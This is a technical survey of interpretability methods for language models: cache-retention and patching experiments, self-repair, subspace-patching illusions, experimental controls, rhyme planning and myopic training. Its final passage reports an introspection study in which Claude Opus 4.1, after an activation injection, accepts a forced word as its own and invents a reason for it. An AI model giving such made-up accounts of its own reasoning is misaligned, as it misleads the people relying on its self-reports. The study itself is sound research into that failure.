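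Mistral 7B uses sliding-window attention in every layer, and Glimmer uses it in three layers out of four. The Qwen2.5 models and Llama don't use it. Training with local attention may therefore teach models to pass information along, but the five models also differ in size, training data and numerical precision. Accuracy at offset +2 rises with model size, except that Mistral 7B is more accurate than the slightly larger Llama. DeLise and Cromelin propose testing the local-attention explanation directly by training matched models with and without a rolling cache.

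### Changing the text that was removed

A run with retained states and a run with recomputed states differ in more than their history. For example, only one has had entries deleted from its cache. *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (Cai and Cai, 2026) avoids this difference by deleting the source in both runs and using different source content in each.

In their basic test, a log contains the event "register S is online" and, later, the event "M mirrors S". After the model has processed the whole log, they remove the cache entries for the first event, keep those for the second and an unrelated decoy, and ask for the state of M. They then repeat the run with "offline" in place of "online" in the first event. The remaining tokens and their positions match in both runs, so a difference between the two answers must come from the deleted event.

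In Qwen3-8B, the answers followed the deleted event in all 99 pairs where they differed and could be scored. In similar tests, they followed it in 90 pairs and not in 1 for Ministral-3-8B, and in 80 pairs and not in 0 for Gemma 4 12B. In a repeat with 256 pairs on Qwen3-8B, the effect occurred in about half. The answers differed in 131 pairs, and 130 of these followed the deleted event. The deleted event made no difference in the other 125.

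Cai and Cai also tested a chain: M1 mirrors S, M2 mirrors M1, and T mirrors M2. With the source deleted, Qwen3-8B answered a question about T correctly 69.9% of the time when it could read only the first link. It scored 46.5% with only the second link, 48.4% with only the third, and 46.5% with both, about the same as when it had only the text of the links. Adding the first link to the other two raised the score to 70.7%. The model therefore stores the state at the first link and follows the later links back to re-read it, rather than updating the state from link to link.

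A failed retention test is weak evidence that a state is absent. Qwen3-8B recovered a two-valued state from the retained events 93.4% of the time, but it was near chance with four or eight possible values and recovered none of 192 three-digit numbers. Linear probes still read the states with up to eight possible values almost perfectly from the cached values. Recovery also depended on the wording of the retained event, falling from 94% with "was made consistent with" to 52% with "was written from", although probes read the state equally well in both. A model that keeps a running total could therefore fail this test because it can't report the number from its cached states.

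### When the source text is still readable

The retention design shows that later states can keep information after its source text is gone. But a model may not use those states when it can still read the source. To test this, researchers have to keep the source text and change the later states so that they conflict with it.

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) uses prompts in which a field, such as a customer's account role, determines the right action under a stated rule. Li replaced the field's cached states with those for a new value and kept all later cached states unchanged. The score is the share of the expected change in the decision that this edit produces. In Llama 3.1 8B the score was −0.028, so the model still acted on the old value. Recomputing the later states as well raised the score to 1.0.

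To check what the later states held, Li kept the field the same and changed one word in the rule, which reversed the right action. Copying the states after that word from one run to the other transferred the whole change in the decision, with scores of 0.998 to 1.009 in three models. Copying only the states at the changed word transferred none of it. The later states therefore held the result of applying the rule to the field, not just a copy of the field.

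Li's claim that the field drives less than 1% of the decision does not hold in every case. Editing the field alone scored 0.137 in Mistral 7B, and 0.55 in Llama 3.1 70B when the field was part of a stored memory document. When Qwen3-8B could reason in writing, editing the field alone was enough, because the model read the field again. This matches Dai and Fan's result for objects that swap places. The prompts give the model only one decision to store, so they don't test whether it updates a state from token to token.

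Information can also reach the answer through filler tokens. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and put filler dots between the question and the answer. The dots raised accuracy from 54% to about 72%. They then took pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts, and copied the cached states of 100 dots from one run (the donor) into the other. The donor's answer rose from an average rank of 96 to 11 among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The second run's own question was still in the text, so the model uses the dots' cached states even when it can read the question, but in most cases they didn't decide the answer.

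*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) swaps cached states in both directions between a run with an earlier edit and one without it. It reports that replacing only the values in the tested layers reproduced about 54% of the effect, and replacing only the keys reproduced about 14%.

In ordinary use, the remaining text often makes retained states unnecessary. Cai and Cai deleted the tool output that first contained the answer in 247 research tasks run by Qwen3-8B. The model could still recover the answer in 242 of them, but in 232 the answer also appeared elsewhere in the text. Retaining the states added 1.35 to the log-odds of the right answer, compared with 32.3 for leaving that output in place.

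### What happens to positions

Deleting text and recomputing the rest removes what the later states held about the deleted text and also moves the remaining tokens closer together. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Positions Are Not Facts*. Their 600 prompts give a set of facts and then update some of them. For example, the creator of a comic character changes from Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. The answer to a question about the earlier records should still be Dark Horse Comics.

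The researchers hid the old creator record, then either recomputed the later states in place or kept them and moved them together. The table shows accuracy on questions about the earlier records.

| Model | Later states kept | Recomputed, positions unchanged | Kept, but moved together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 74.0% | 32.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80.2% | 60.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 82.3% | 44.8% | 82.2% |

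Moving the states made almost no difference, so the loss came from recomputing them. But recomputing them also raised Qwen3 32B's accuracy on questions about the current facts from 84.2% to 95.7%, so traces of the old record in the retained states had been interfering. *KVEraser* (2026) describes a way to remove a passage by replacing its cache entries with trained ones, and notes that the reused later states still reflect the passage.

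Moving cached states is safe only with the right adjustments. In models with rotary position encoding, the match between a query at position $u$ and a key at position $p$ depends on the distance between them:

$$\tilde q_u^{\top}\, R(p-u)\, \tilde k_p$$

Here $\tilde q$ and $\tilde k$ are the query and key before rotation, and $R$ is the rotation for that distance. As in the counting experiment, a moved key keeps its old rotation, so the researcher has to rotate it again. Values need no change. Li moved a precomputed memory document to a new place in the prompt. The model's decisions agreed with those after full recomputation 78% of the time when the keys were rotated again, and 18% of the time when they were not. The first tokens of a moved passage cause a further error because the model computed their cached states without the new preceding text. Recomputing one of those tokens removed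 most of the difference in Llama 3.1 8B.

Some methods keep different cached entries in different layers and heads. *Compression Does Not End at Selection* (2026) renumbers each list of retained entries consecutively, in their original order. It lines up the ends of the lists, because lists of different lengths that all started at zero would end at different distances from the new text.

Changing the distance between the question and the retained state can also look like an effect of content. Cai and Cai found that keeping a later event that mentioned the register reduced the effect of the deleted source by 0.250, while an event of the same length and at the same position about a different register reduced it by 0.198. Most of the reduction therefore came from the extra event and the more distant question.

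In sliding-window models, packing the retained cache entries together changes which ones fall within the window. In Gemma 4 12B, for example, 40 of the 48 layers can read only the nearest 1,024 entries. Cai and Cai compared packed entries with entries left in their original places. The two versions gave the same first token in 29 of 32 cases when the source was about 200 tokens back, but in only 4 of 32 when it was about 1,590 tokens back. A researcher who packs the cache may therefore mistake the effect of the new layout for the effect of the missing text.

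Tests on models that combine attention with recurrent layers need a further control, because information can remain in the recurrent state even if no retained key or value holds it. Zhou and colleagues hid old records from the attention layers of Qwen3.8 27B but kept the states of its recurrent layers, which had already processed those records.

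## How these tests give wrong answers

A test can miss a state that the model does carry, usually because another part of the model supplies the same information. A test can also produce an effect that never occurs in the model's normal computation. Guarding against one error can make the other worse. For example, patching more of the model at once makes a backup source less likely to mask the state, but it can also create a combination of activations that no ordinary text would produce.

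### Two sources for one state

Suppose a model must output whether a list has contained a 5 so far, a running state with two values. In layer 1, position 2 reads position 1 and records whether either position holds a 5. In layer 2, position 4 reads that record and also reads the number at position 1 directly. Its MLP outputs "yes" if either source contains a 5.

The lists 5, 3, 1, 4 and 2, 3, 1, 4 have the same token at position 2 but different histories. The table shows the answer at position 4 when activations from a run on the other list replace one or both sources.

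| Replaced source | Answer for 5, 3, 1, 4 | Answer for 2, 3, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | no |
| The record at position 2 | yes | yes |
| The direct reading of position 1 | yes | yes |
| Both | no | yes |

For 5, 3, 1, 4, patching the record changes nothing, and neither does patching the direct reading. The first result would also occur in a model that rederives the state, and the second in a model that relies on the record. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could reach the wrong conclusion, and one who ran both might decide that the model uses neither source.

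As in the either-or circuit described earlier, swapping donor and recipient exposes both sources.

### Backups that respond to damage

In this example, both sources are active all the time. Language models also have components that change what they do when an earlier component fails. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give a minimal version. An output $y$ is the sum of a component $x$, which normally equals $u$, and a backup $f$:

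$$y = x + f, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a normal run, $x$ supplies the whole output. If a researcher sets $x$ to 0, the backup supplies $u$ and the output stays the same, so $x$ wrongly appears to contribute nothing.

They found a partial version of this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one attention layer's output at the last position with its output from other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added to the logit of the model's original top answer. In their examples, a later attention layer added more than before, and late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. When the replaced output came from a middle layer, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that such backups come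 from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect (DE) is the amount that its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, without passing through later components. They define

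$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

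Some of this repair involves no backup component. Before the output, the model divides its final vector by a factor $S$ that reflects the vector's size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else reacts and the factor becomes $S'$, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

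If the logit is 10, the head adds 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. A 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than a third of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. For one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the scaling factor shrank in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and in every case when they replaced it with zeros. This is another reason to replace activations with real ones instead of zeros.

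Both studies measured repair at the position that makes the prediction. They did not test whether a later position rebuilds a running state after an earlier position has lost it.

### Redundant layers in factual recall

Hochman and colleagues looked for redundancy at an earlier position, the name in prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They passed the name's vector through only some of the layers and filled in the others from a run with a different name. They searched for small sets of layers with which the model still answered correctly, using 2,000 prompts for each of two models.

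| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average last layer of the main set | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Main sets that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with an alternative set | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer of the alternative set | 13.9 | 18.1 |

In about a third of prompts, the early layers of one set also worked with the later layers of the other. A researcher who disabled one layer at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that a layer doesn't matter, because another layer could take over its role.

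Joint interventions were much more effective. Hochman and colleagues ran the chosen layers, then overwrote the name's vector with one for a different name in every layer above them. Both models then answered wrongly in more than 94% of cases.

They also found that later positions read the name at more than one depth. When they kept the finished vector in all the higher layers but replaced the vector in every lower layer with the one from the other name's run, LLaMA no longer gave the correct answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. A patch at one layer can therefore miss a state that later positions read from several layers.

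The redundancy here is across layers at one position, not across positions. Hochman and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the models use the alternative layers without intervention. Even if these backups matter only during the experiment, they would still hide the effect of a patch.

### Patching several sites at once

The fix is to patch every place that could hold a copy of the state. In the list 2, 3, 1, 4, that means patching positions 2 and 3 together and keeping the replacements in all higher layers, so that neither position can rebuild the state.

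Patching every position in a layer can't show whether the model carries a state forward or rebuilds it, because the patch produces the donor's answer either way. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that replacing all the vectors in one layer has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole input, since everything above depends only on that layer. The proof assumes two inputs of the same length and an ordinary layered model. To test for a running state, the patch should leave out the positions whose tokens differ between the two lists.

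This rule still misses the record in the list 5, 3, 1, 4, because position 4 can read the 5 directly. The researcher can replace that direct reading in two runs and patch the record in only one. The model answers "yes" with the original record and "no" with the donor's, so the record is enough to decide the answer. The test doesn't show which source the intact model uses, and there may be no single answer when either source is enough. McGrath and colleagues raise the same problem for self-repair, where one could credit either the component that normally does the computation or the one that takes over.

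Testing every combination of vectors is impractical, because a model with 12 layers and 100 positions has 1,200 vectors to patch and 719,400 pairs of them. Researchers can start with large groups, such as all positions in a sentence over a band of layers, and then split each group that has an effect. If a group has an effect and neither half does, each half can probably compensate for the other. The two routes to the colon in Gandikota and colleagues' vision model showed this pattern.

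### Effects that the model doesn't normally produce

Even when every vector in a patched run comes from ordinary text, the combination may never occur in any text. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example from Pythia-410M, which had to continue short movie reviews with a positive or a negative word. At layer 14, copying the vectors at the adjective and the verb from a review of the opposite kind had 120.3% of the effect on the output that swapping the whole review had. At layer 15, the figure was 121.7%. The mixed run's output was therefore more extreme than that of either real run. This happened in only one of the seven models in that experiment.

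Grant and colleagues (2026) show that interventions can push a network's activations outside their usual range and activate hidden pathways. Sutter and colleagues (2025) found that a map trained to link a network's activations to an algorithm sometimes matches the algorithm more often than the network gives the right answer. They suggest that the map itself may have learned the task.

Copying a whole vector can also transfer properties that the researcher didn't intend to test. Liang and colleagues studied a second looped transformer that keeps the current entity at a fixed position and applies the relations in the list to it one by one. They replaced the vector of a relation the model was about to use with the same token's vector from two passes later in the same run. The model skipped the relation, and accuracy at that step fell from 100% to 9.4%. They then added one fixed vector, based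 on the average difference between the vectors of relations the model was about to use and those it had already used. This brought accuracy back to 100%, while a random vector of the same length left it at 9.4%.

The vector at a relation therefore indicates both which relation it is and whether the model has already used it. In the looped model described earlier, an old copy of an entity's vector was readable but useless for the next step. Adding a similar fixed vector raised the probability of the correct next entity from 0.038 to 0.698.

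### Waking an unused route

The best-known dispute about artificial effects concerns patches that replace only the part of a vector along a single direction $v$ of length 1. Researchers often find the direction with distributed alignment search, which trains $v$ until the patch produces the donor's answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that the search can find a direction the model doesn't use. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs the third plus twice the second, which always equals $x$. The table uses a recipient with $x = 5$ and a donor with $x = 8$.

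| Patched part | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First value | (8, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Second value | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second values | (8, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction midway between the first and second | (6.5, 1.5, 5) | 8 |
| Direction at right angles to it in the same plane | (6.5, −1.5, 5) | 2 |
| Third value | (5, 0, 8) | 8 |

The first value differs between the two runs but has no effect on the output. The second value would affect the output, but it is always 0 without the patch. Patching along the direction midway between them adds half of the first value's difference of 3 to the second value, which is doubled in the output, so the output rises by 3. The patch makes the network behave as if $x$ were 8, although $x$ normally affects the output only through the third value.

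Patching the first two values completely has no effect, yet patching one direction within them has the full effect. The reason is that the direction at right angles has the opposite effect. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the donor's and the recipient's vectors, and $w$ the output's sensitivity to each value. The effect of a patch along $v$ is

$$e(v) = (v \cdot \Delta)(v \cdot w)$$

Here $\Delta = (3, 0, 3)$ and $w = (0, 2, 1)$. The midway direction contributes $(3/\sqrt{2})(2/\sqrt{2}) = 3$, the one at right angles to it contributes −3, and the third value contributes 3. These add up to 3, the effect of replacing everything. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the contributions also add up to the full effect in real networks, to first order in $\Delta$.

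Makelov and colleagues then found a case in GPT-2-small, using the sentences about Mary and John. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the heads that pass on the position of the repeated name and those that copy the other name, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. A matrix turns the MLP's 3,072 hidden values into 768 numbers for the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer can't affect the output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name when the donor sentence had the two names in the opposite order. At 100% the preference disappears.

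| Patched part | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| All hidden values of the layer 8 MLP | −8% |
| Trained direction in those values | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% |
| The part that can't | 0% |
| Whole residual stream vector after layer 8 | 123.6% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Replacing everything in the MLP slightly helped the model, while replacing one trained direction removed almost half of the model's preference. Splitting that direction in two left little of the effect in either part, as expected from the toy network. Makelov and colleagues suggest using this split as a test and also checking how much each part varies between ordinary examples.

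Their argument also depends on how common such directions are. They expect one in almost every MLP between two components that exchange information, and find it implausible that all of these MLPs take part. Further experiments led them to regard the direction in the residual stream as genuine.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 and, according to Tanyel and Ayvaz, dispute that the patch activates a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues concede that, in the toy network, a rotation of the hidden layer's coordinates turns the supposedly false direction into the one that carries the signal. The other two directions then become the ignored one and the unused one. The network computes the same function either way, so the labels depend on the choice of coordinates, which leaves the interpretation open to dispute. Makelov and colleagues answer that in a real transformer such a rotation would have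 to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

For a running state, comparing a trained direction with the whole vector avoids most of this dispute. Suppose patching a trained direction at position 2 changes the answer at position 4 from 10 to 13, but copying the donor's whole vector to position 2 has no effect. The whole vector contains everything the donor's position 2 holds, including its total, so the first result is weak evidence that the model carries the total forward.

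### Why training inflates the effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why trained directions so often beat the whole vector. A patch along $v$ has a large effect if the two runs differ along $v$ and the output is sensitive to $v$. Training that rewards a larger effect therefore selects a compromise between the direction in which the runs differ and the direction that the output reads. If $\theta$ is the angle between these two and they are the same for all pairs of inputs, the largest effect of a single direction is approximately

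$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

times the effect of the whole vector. This is 1.2 times at 45°, 1.5 times at 60° and 3.4 times at 80°.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the explanation on 14 models. They started with the vector that the model turns into its output, where copying the whole vector has exactly the same effect as swapping the input. On the movie reviews, trained directions in six small models had 2.0 to 4.8 times that effect. When they changed only the training objective, so that the directions were trained to match the effect of swapping the input instead of to produce the largest possible effect, the directions' effect came close to it. Inside the networks, trained directions had a larger effect than copying the whole vector at most sites, including some where copying the whole vector had no significant effect.

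These were sites in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had considered less prone to illusions. Their own direction there also scored higher than the whole vector, 140.7% against 123.6%. The extra 17 points may reflect how the direction was trained and not how well it captures the name's position, though this doesn't make the direction false.

This risk is lower for probes because they aren't trained on the effect of the patch. In the simple case the formula describes, patching along a direction fitted only to differences between activations has the same effect as patching the whole vector.

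Even a null result from patching the whole vector can mislead if another position holds a copy. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also patch each site together with one other part of the same layer. If the site adds more to the effect of that joint patch than it produces alone, they use the larger value.

### Controls

Each control in the table tests a different explanation for an effect on later positions.

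| Control | Expected result if the state is carried | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Write the recipient's own activations back | No change | Errors in the code or the procedure |
| Use a donor with the same state and a different history | No change | Other information in the donor's vector |
| Use a random vector of the same length | No shift towards the donor's answer | Any disturbance of that size |
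| Use a donor with a different state from the same position | The answer still follows the state | A signal for position instead of the state |
| Edit the state by several amounts | The answer moves by matching amounts | Damage that happens to give the expected answer |

Writing the recipient's own activations back into it should by definition change nothing, apart from rounding errors. This also gives a baseline, as the sham edits did in Dai and Fan's experiment with objects that swap places.

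A donor with the same state shows how much of the effect comes from something other than the change in state. In Liang and colleagues' test at the twelfth relation, a donor with the same entity caused more than half the drop caused by a donor with a different entity. With the different-entity donor, the model gave a probability of 0.320 to that donor's next entity. This is better evidence than the drop, because general damage would be unlikely to favour that one entity.

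Comparing against random vectors matters most when researchers try many patches and count any success. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, had two models solve school arithmetic problems, once with written reasoning and once with an immediate answer. They copied one vector at a time from the reasoning run into the last prompt position of the immediate-answer run and let the model continue. LLaMA 3.1 8B answered 8.7% of the problems correctly without reasoning, but at least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems.

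The 99.5% overstates how much the vectors contain, because each problem allowed one attempt per reasoning token at each of about half the layers. With 100 tokens and 16 layers, that is 1,600 attempts. If each independently had a 0.5% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one would succeed 99.97% of the time. On average, a patch succeeded only about 20% to 31% of the time, depending on the group of layers. When the researchers replaced the successful vectors with random ones of the same length, 20.7% of those patches still gave the right answer.

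The remaining successes could occur because the copied vector holds part of the solution, or because it holds only the instruction to reason step by step, which the model then follows. Many of the successful patches did make the model write out its reasoning. Patching in a vector from a different problem would distinguish between these explanations, because that vector would hold the same instruction but not the solution.

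Random vectors are a fairly easy control to pass. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most of the directions the model uses, so it may have little effect even where a vector from unrelated text would have a large one. A stricter test uses both random vectors and vectors from unrelated text as controls.

Matching positions keeps a position signal from being mistaken for a state. Liang and colleagues also tested mismatched positions by moving the donor's vector from the twelfth relation to the eleventh. The donor's next entity then had a probability of 0.059 at the thirteenth relation, compared with 0.320 when the vector stayed at the twelfth. Moving the vector to the fourteenth left the prediction at the thirteenth unchanged, as the causal mask requires.

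Editing the state by several amounts catches edits that give the expected answer for only one of them. If a researcher changes the running total at position 2 of the list 2, 3, 1, 4 from 5 to 6, 7, 8 and 9 in separate runs, a model that carries the total forward should answer 11, 12, 13 and 14. If the edit merely damages the computation, the model might answer 13 once but is unlikely to get all four.

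Edits should keep values within the range that real text produces. If the numbers run from 1 to 5, the total at position 2 lies between 2 and 10. Setting it to 40 creates a vector that never occurs there, so the edit's success or failure would be weak evidence about how the model handles ordinary lists.

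## Plans, intentions and emotions in large models

Researchers can calculate a running total from the text, so they can check it at any point. The text doesn't show which rhyme a model has planned, whether it meant to say a word, or how it has judged a speaker's mood, but researchers can still apply the same experimental designs to these states.

### Choosing a rhyme at the line break

A model writing a rhyming couplet could pick the last word of the second line when it gets there, or choose candidates before the line begins. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

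The researchers trained a second network to imitate Haiku's MLPs using many separate features, each active in a narrow range of contexts and therefore easier to label. At the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Features for the rhyme sound, active at the word "it", fed into them. The researchers found planned-word features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the second network may have missed the features.

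The researchers then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" at a single token, added a feature for "green" from another poem, and measured the probability of the last word. They repeated this at each token, and the edit had an effect only at the line break. The plan also influenced words before the rhyme. The "rabbit" features contributed to the word "like", and when the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote towards "habit" instead.

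In a larger test, they added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems and let the model write the whole second line. The line ended in that word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, adding the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme.

These edits can distinguish a stored plan from one that the model forms again from the text. The first line is the same with and without the edit, so a model that chose its last word by looking back at "light" would still have rhymed. The 70% figure alone doesn't show that the plan was stored, because the edit might change only the first few words, and a line that starts "Upon the meadow's verdant" could easily end in "green" without any stored plan. Measuring the last word's probability while holding the rest of the line fixed rules this out, because the two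 runs then differ only in their activations.

The experiment doesn't show how the plan gets from the line break to the last word. The last position may read the line break directly, or the words in between may relay the plan. The planned-word features were active only at the line break, which counts against the words in between relaying the plan in the same form, but they could hold it in a form the features don't capture. Holding those words at their original activations while editing the line break would settle this. The intact model may also check the rhyme sound again at the end of the line, and a strong added feature could override that check.

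### The line break in open models

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same mechanism in 14 open models from three families, using only probes and activation patching. They used pairs of prompts such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the same line ending in "fear". They copied activations from one prompt's run into the other's and counted how often the model's second line rhymed with the last word of the prompt the activations came from. They tested five pairs, with 20 samples each.

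The researchers patched either the rhyme word, which differs between the two prompts, or the line break, which is the same token in both and so meets the same-token condition. The table shows the share of second lines that rhymed with the donor's word when they patched one position in every layer.

| Model | Rhyme word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
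| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time in that model, the effect of the rhyme word dropped sharply around layer 30, while the effect of the line break rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33. The 95% confidence interval for the peak is wide, from 48% to 78%, because there were so few pairs. Patching the comma just before the line break had almost no effect.

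In the larger models of all three families, probes at the line break predicted the last word of the couplet much better than probes at the first word of the second line. In Qwen and Llama, probes can therefore read this information at the line break, even though replacing it there changes nothing. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may attend to the rhyme word and pick up information that no later computation uses.

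However, the failed patches don't rule out that the line break also carries the rhyme as a backup. When the researchers patched the line break, later positions could still attend to the original rhyme word, and the output followed that word instead of the patch. Testing whether the line break could supply the rhyme alone would require patching it and also blocking the second line from attending to the rhyme word.

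In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of them give at least 95% of their attention to the rhyme word. Patching single heads or the top three together had no measurable effect, but patching all five produced the donor's rhyme in 46% of cases. Path patching, which let only the change at the rhyme word reach those heads, raised this to 57%, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole vector. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

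These heads could be copying only the sound of the rhyme word, in which case the line break would restrict the last word without selecting it. The measure doesn't separate the two possibilities, since any word that rhymes with the donor's counts as a success. A better donor would end its first line with the same word as the recipient but make a different ending more likely, perhaps because the poem has a different subject. If patching in its line break made the recipient end on the donor's most likely word, the line break would carry a choice of word. The Anthropic result is more specific because the researchers added a particular word and the model produced it.

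Other work on open models also finds that they rarely plan far ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares a wider range of models on rhymes and question answering by steering them (adding a fixed vector to their activations). Steering changed the rhyme or the answer across models, but according to Ma and Rui's summary, most models with up to 30 billion parameters kept the relevant information at the last word of the first line.

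*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard for planning. The same representation must help cause both the planned word and an earlier word that prepares for it. For example, a model that is about to write "accountant" should write "an" because of that plan. Some models met this standard in simple cases, and suppressing the feature for the planned word changed their output. On couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. Steering could elicit some planning, and more in larger models. Haiku's use of "like" on the way to "rabbit" is the kind of evidence this standard requires. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their result in Gemma doesn't meet this standard.

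### Training a model to ignore the future

The experiments so far test what a trained model does, whereas Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked why a model would store anything for later. The model may compute features that don't help at the current position but will help at later ones, which they call pre-caching. Or the features that best predict the next token may also happen to help at later positions, which they call breadcrumbs.

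Ordinary training allows both. A language model learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its prediction error, and the error at position $j$ also depends on what the model computed at earlier positions. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as used at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the error at position $j$, the full adjustment follows

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

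The terms with $j > i$ train each position to compute information useful at later ones. Wu and colleagues removed these terms and called this myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier positions, but training treats the vectors there as fixed inputs, so the computation at those positions isn't trained to help later predictions. The myopia gap is the error of the best myopic model minus that of the best ordinary one. A large gap means good performance depends on pre-caching.

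They first built a task that should reward pre-caching. Each position receives a random number $x_n$ and has to output

$$y_n = \begin{cases} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{with probability } p \\ x_n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A second input tells the model which case applies. In the efficient solution, every position computes $\sin(10\,x_n)$ in the first layer, although its own answer doesn't need it, so that later positions can add ten finished values in the second layer. A myopic model has to read ten raw numbers and compute all the sines at once.

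Two-layer models with ordinary training had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on $p$, while myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering 0 gives an error of 1.26. In the ordinary models, probes found the sine of each position's own number after the first layer. These models prepared the sine values even at $p = 0.01$, where there is about a 90% chance ($0.99^{10}$) that none of the next ten positions needs a given value.

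The gap was much smaller on ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-small from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. Its error was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a model that could use nothing from earlier positions. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. They also trained a second model only to predict the next token, using the ordinary model's vectors for the earlier positions. Its error was 3.26, so the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy at the current token to help later ones.

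The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues consider it no longer negligible in the largest. They started these runs from checkpoints that already had ordinary training, so the myopic versions may have kept some features from it. Passages of 64 tokens also leave little room for preparation that helps much later.

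A model can pre-cache without carrying a state forward. In the sine task, each stored value depends only on the number at its own position, and the later position adds up the values from scratch. This report counts that as rederivation, even though the model prepared for it. Conversely, a model that must output a running total at every position computes each total for immediate use, but if the next position reads that total and updates it, the model is carrying a breadcrumb forward. A small myopia gap is therefore not evidence that a model rebuilds its states at every token.

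A plan for the end of a line is a better candidate for pre-caching, because the word right after the line break usually depends little on the rhyme. Later studies of planning fit the growth that Wu and colleagues found. Steering elicits more planning in larger models, and the gap between probes at the line break and at the next word grows with model size. But those studies used ordinarily trained models, so they don't show that the plans formed because they help with future tokens.

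In a separate experiment on multiplication, Wu and colleagues found signs that models need pre-caching to use filler tokens, such as the dots that Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3.

### Did the model mean to say that word?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), first published in 2025 by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, tests whether Claude models consult an earlier intention when asked about their own words. The experimenter shows the model a sentence and asks for the word that comes to mind, but then writes the model's reply, using a random word such as "bread". The experimenter next asks whether the model meant to say that or said it by accident. Models usually answer, correctly, that it was an accident.

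A model could reach this answer in two ways. It could use the text to work out again what it would have said and find that "bread" is unlikely, or it could check a representation of its intended reply that it computed before the reply began. Lindsey treats these as the ends of a range, since a model can draw on anything between the raw input and a finished intention.

To separate them, Lindsey changed the earlier activations without changing the text. He recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the resulting vector at positions before the forced reply. With this injection, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted "bread" as its own word and made up a reason for having thought of it.

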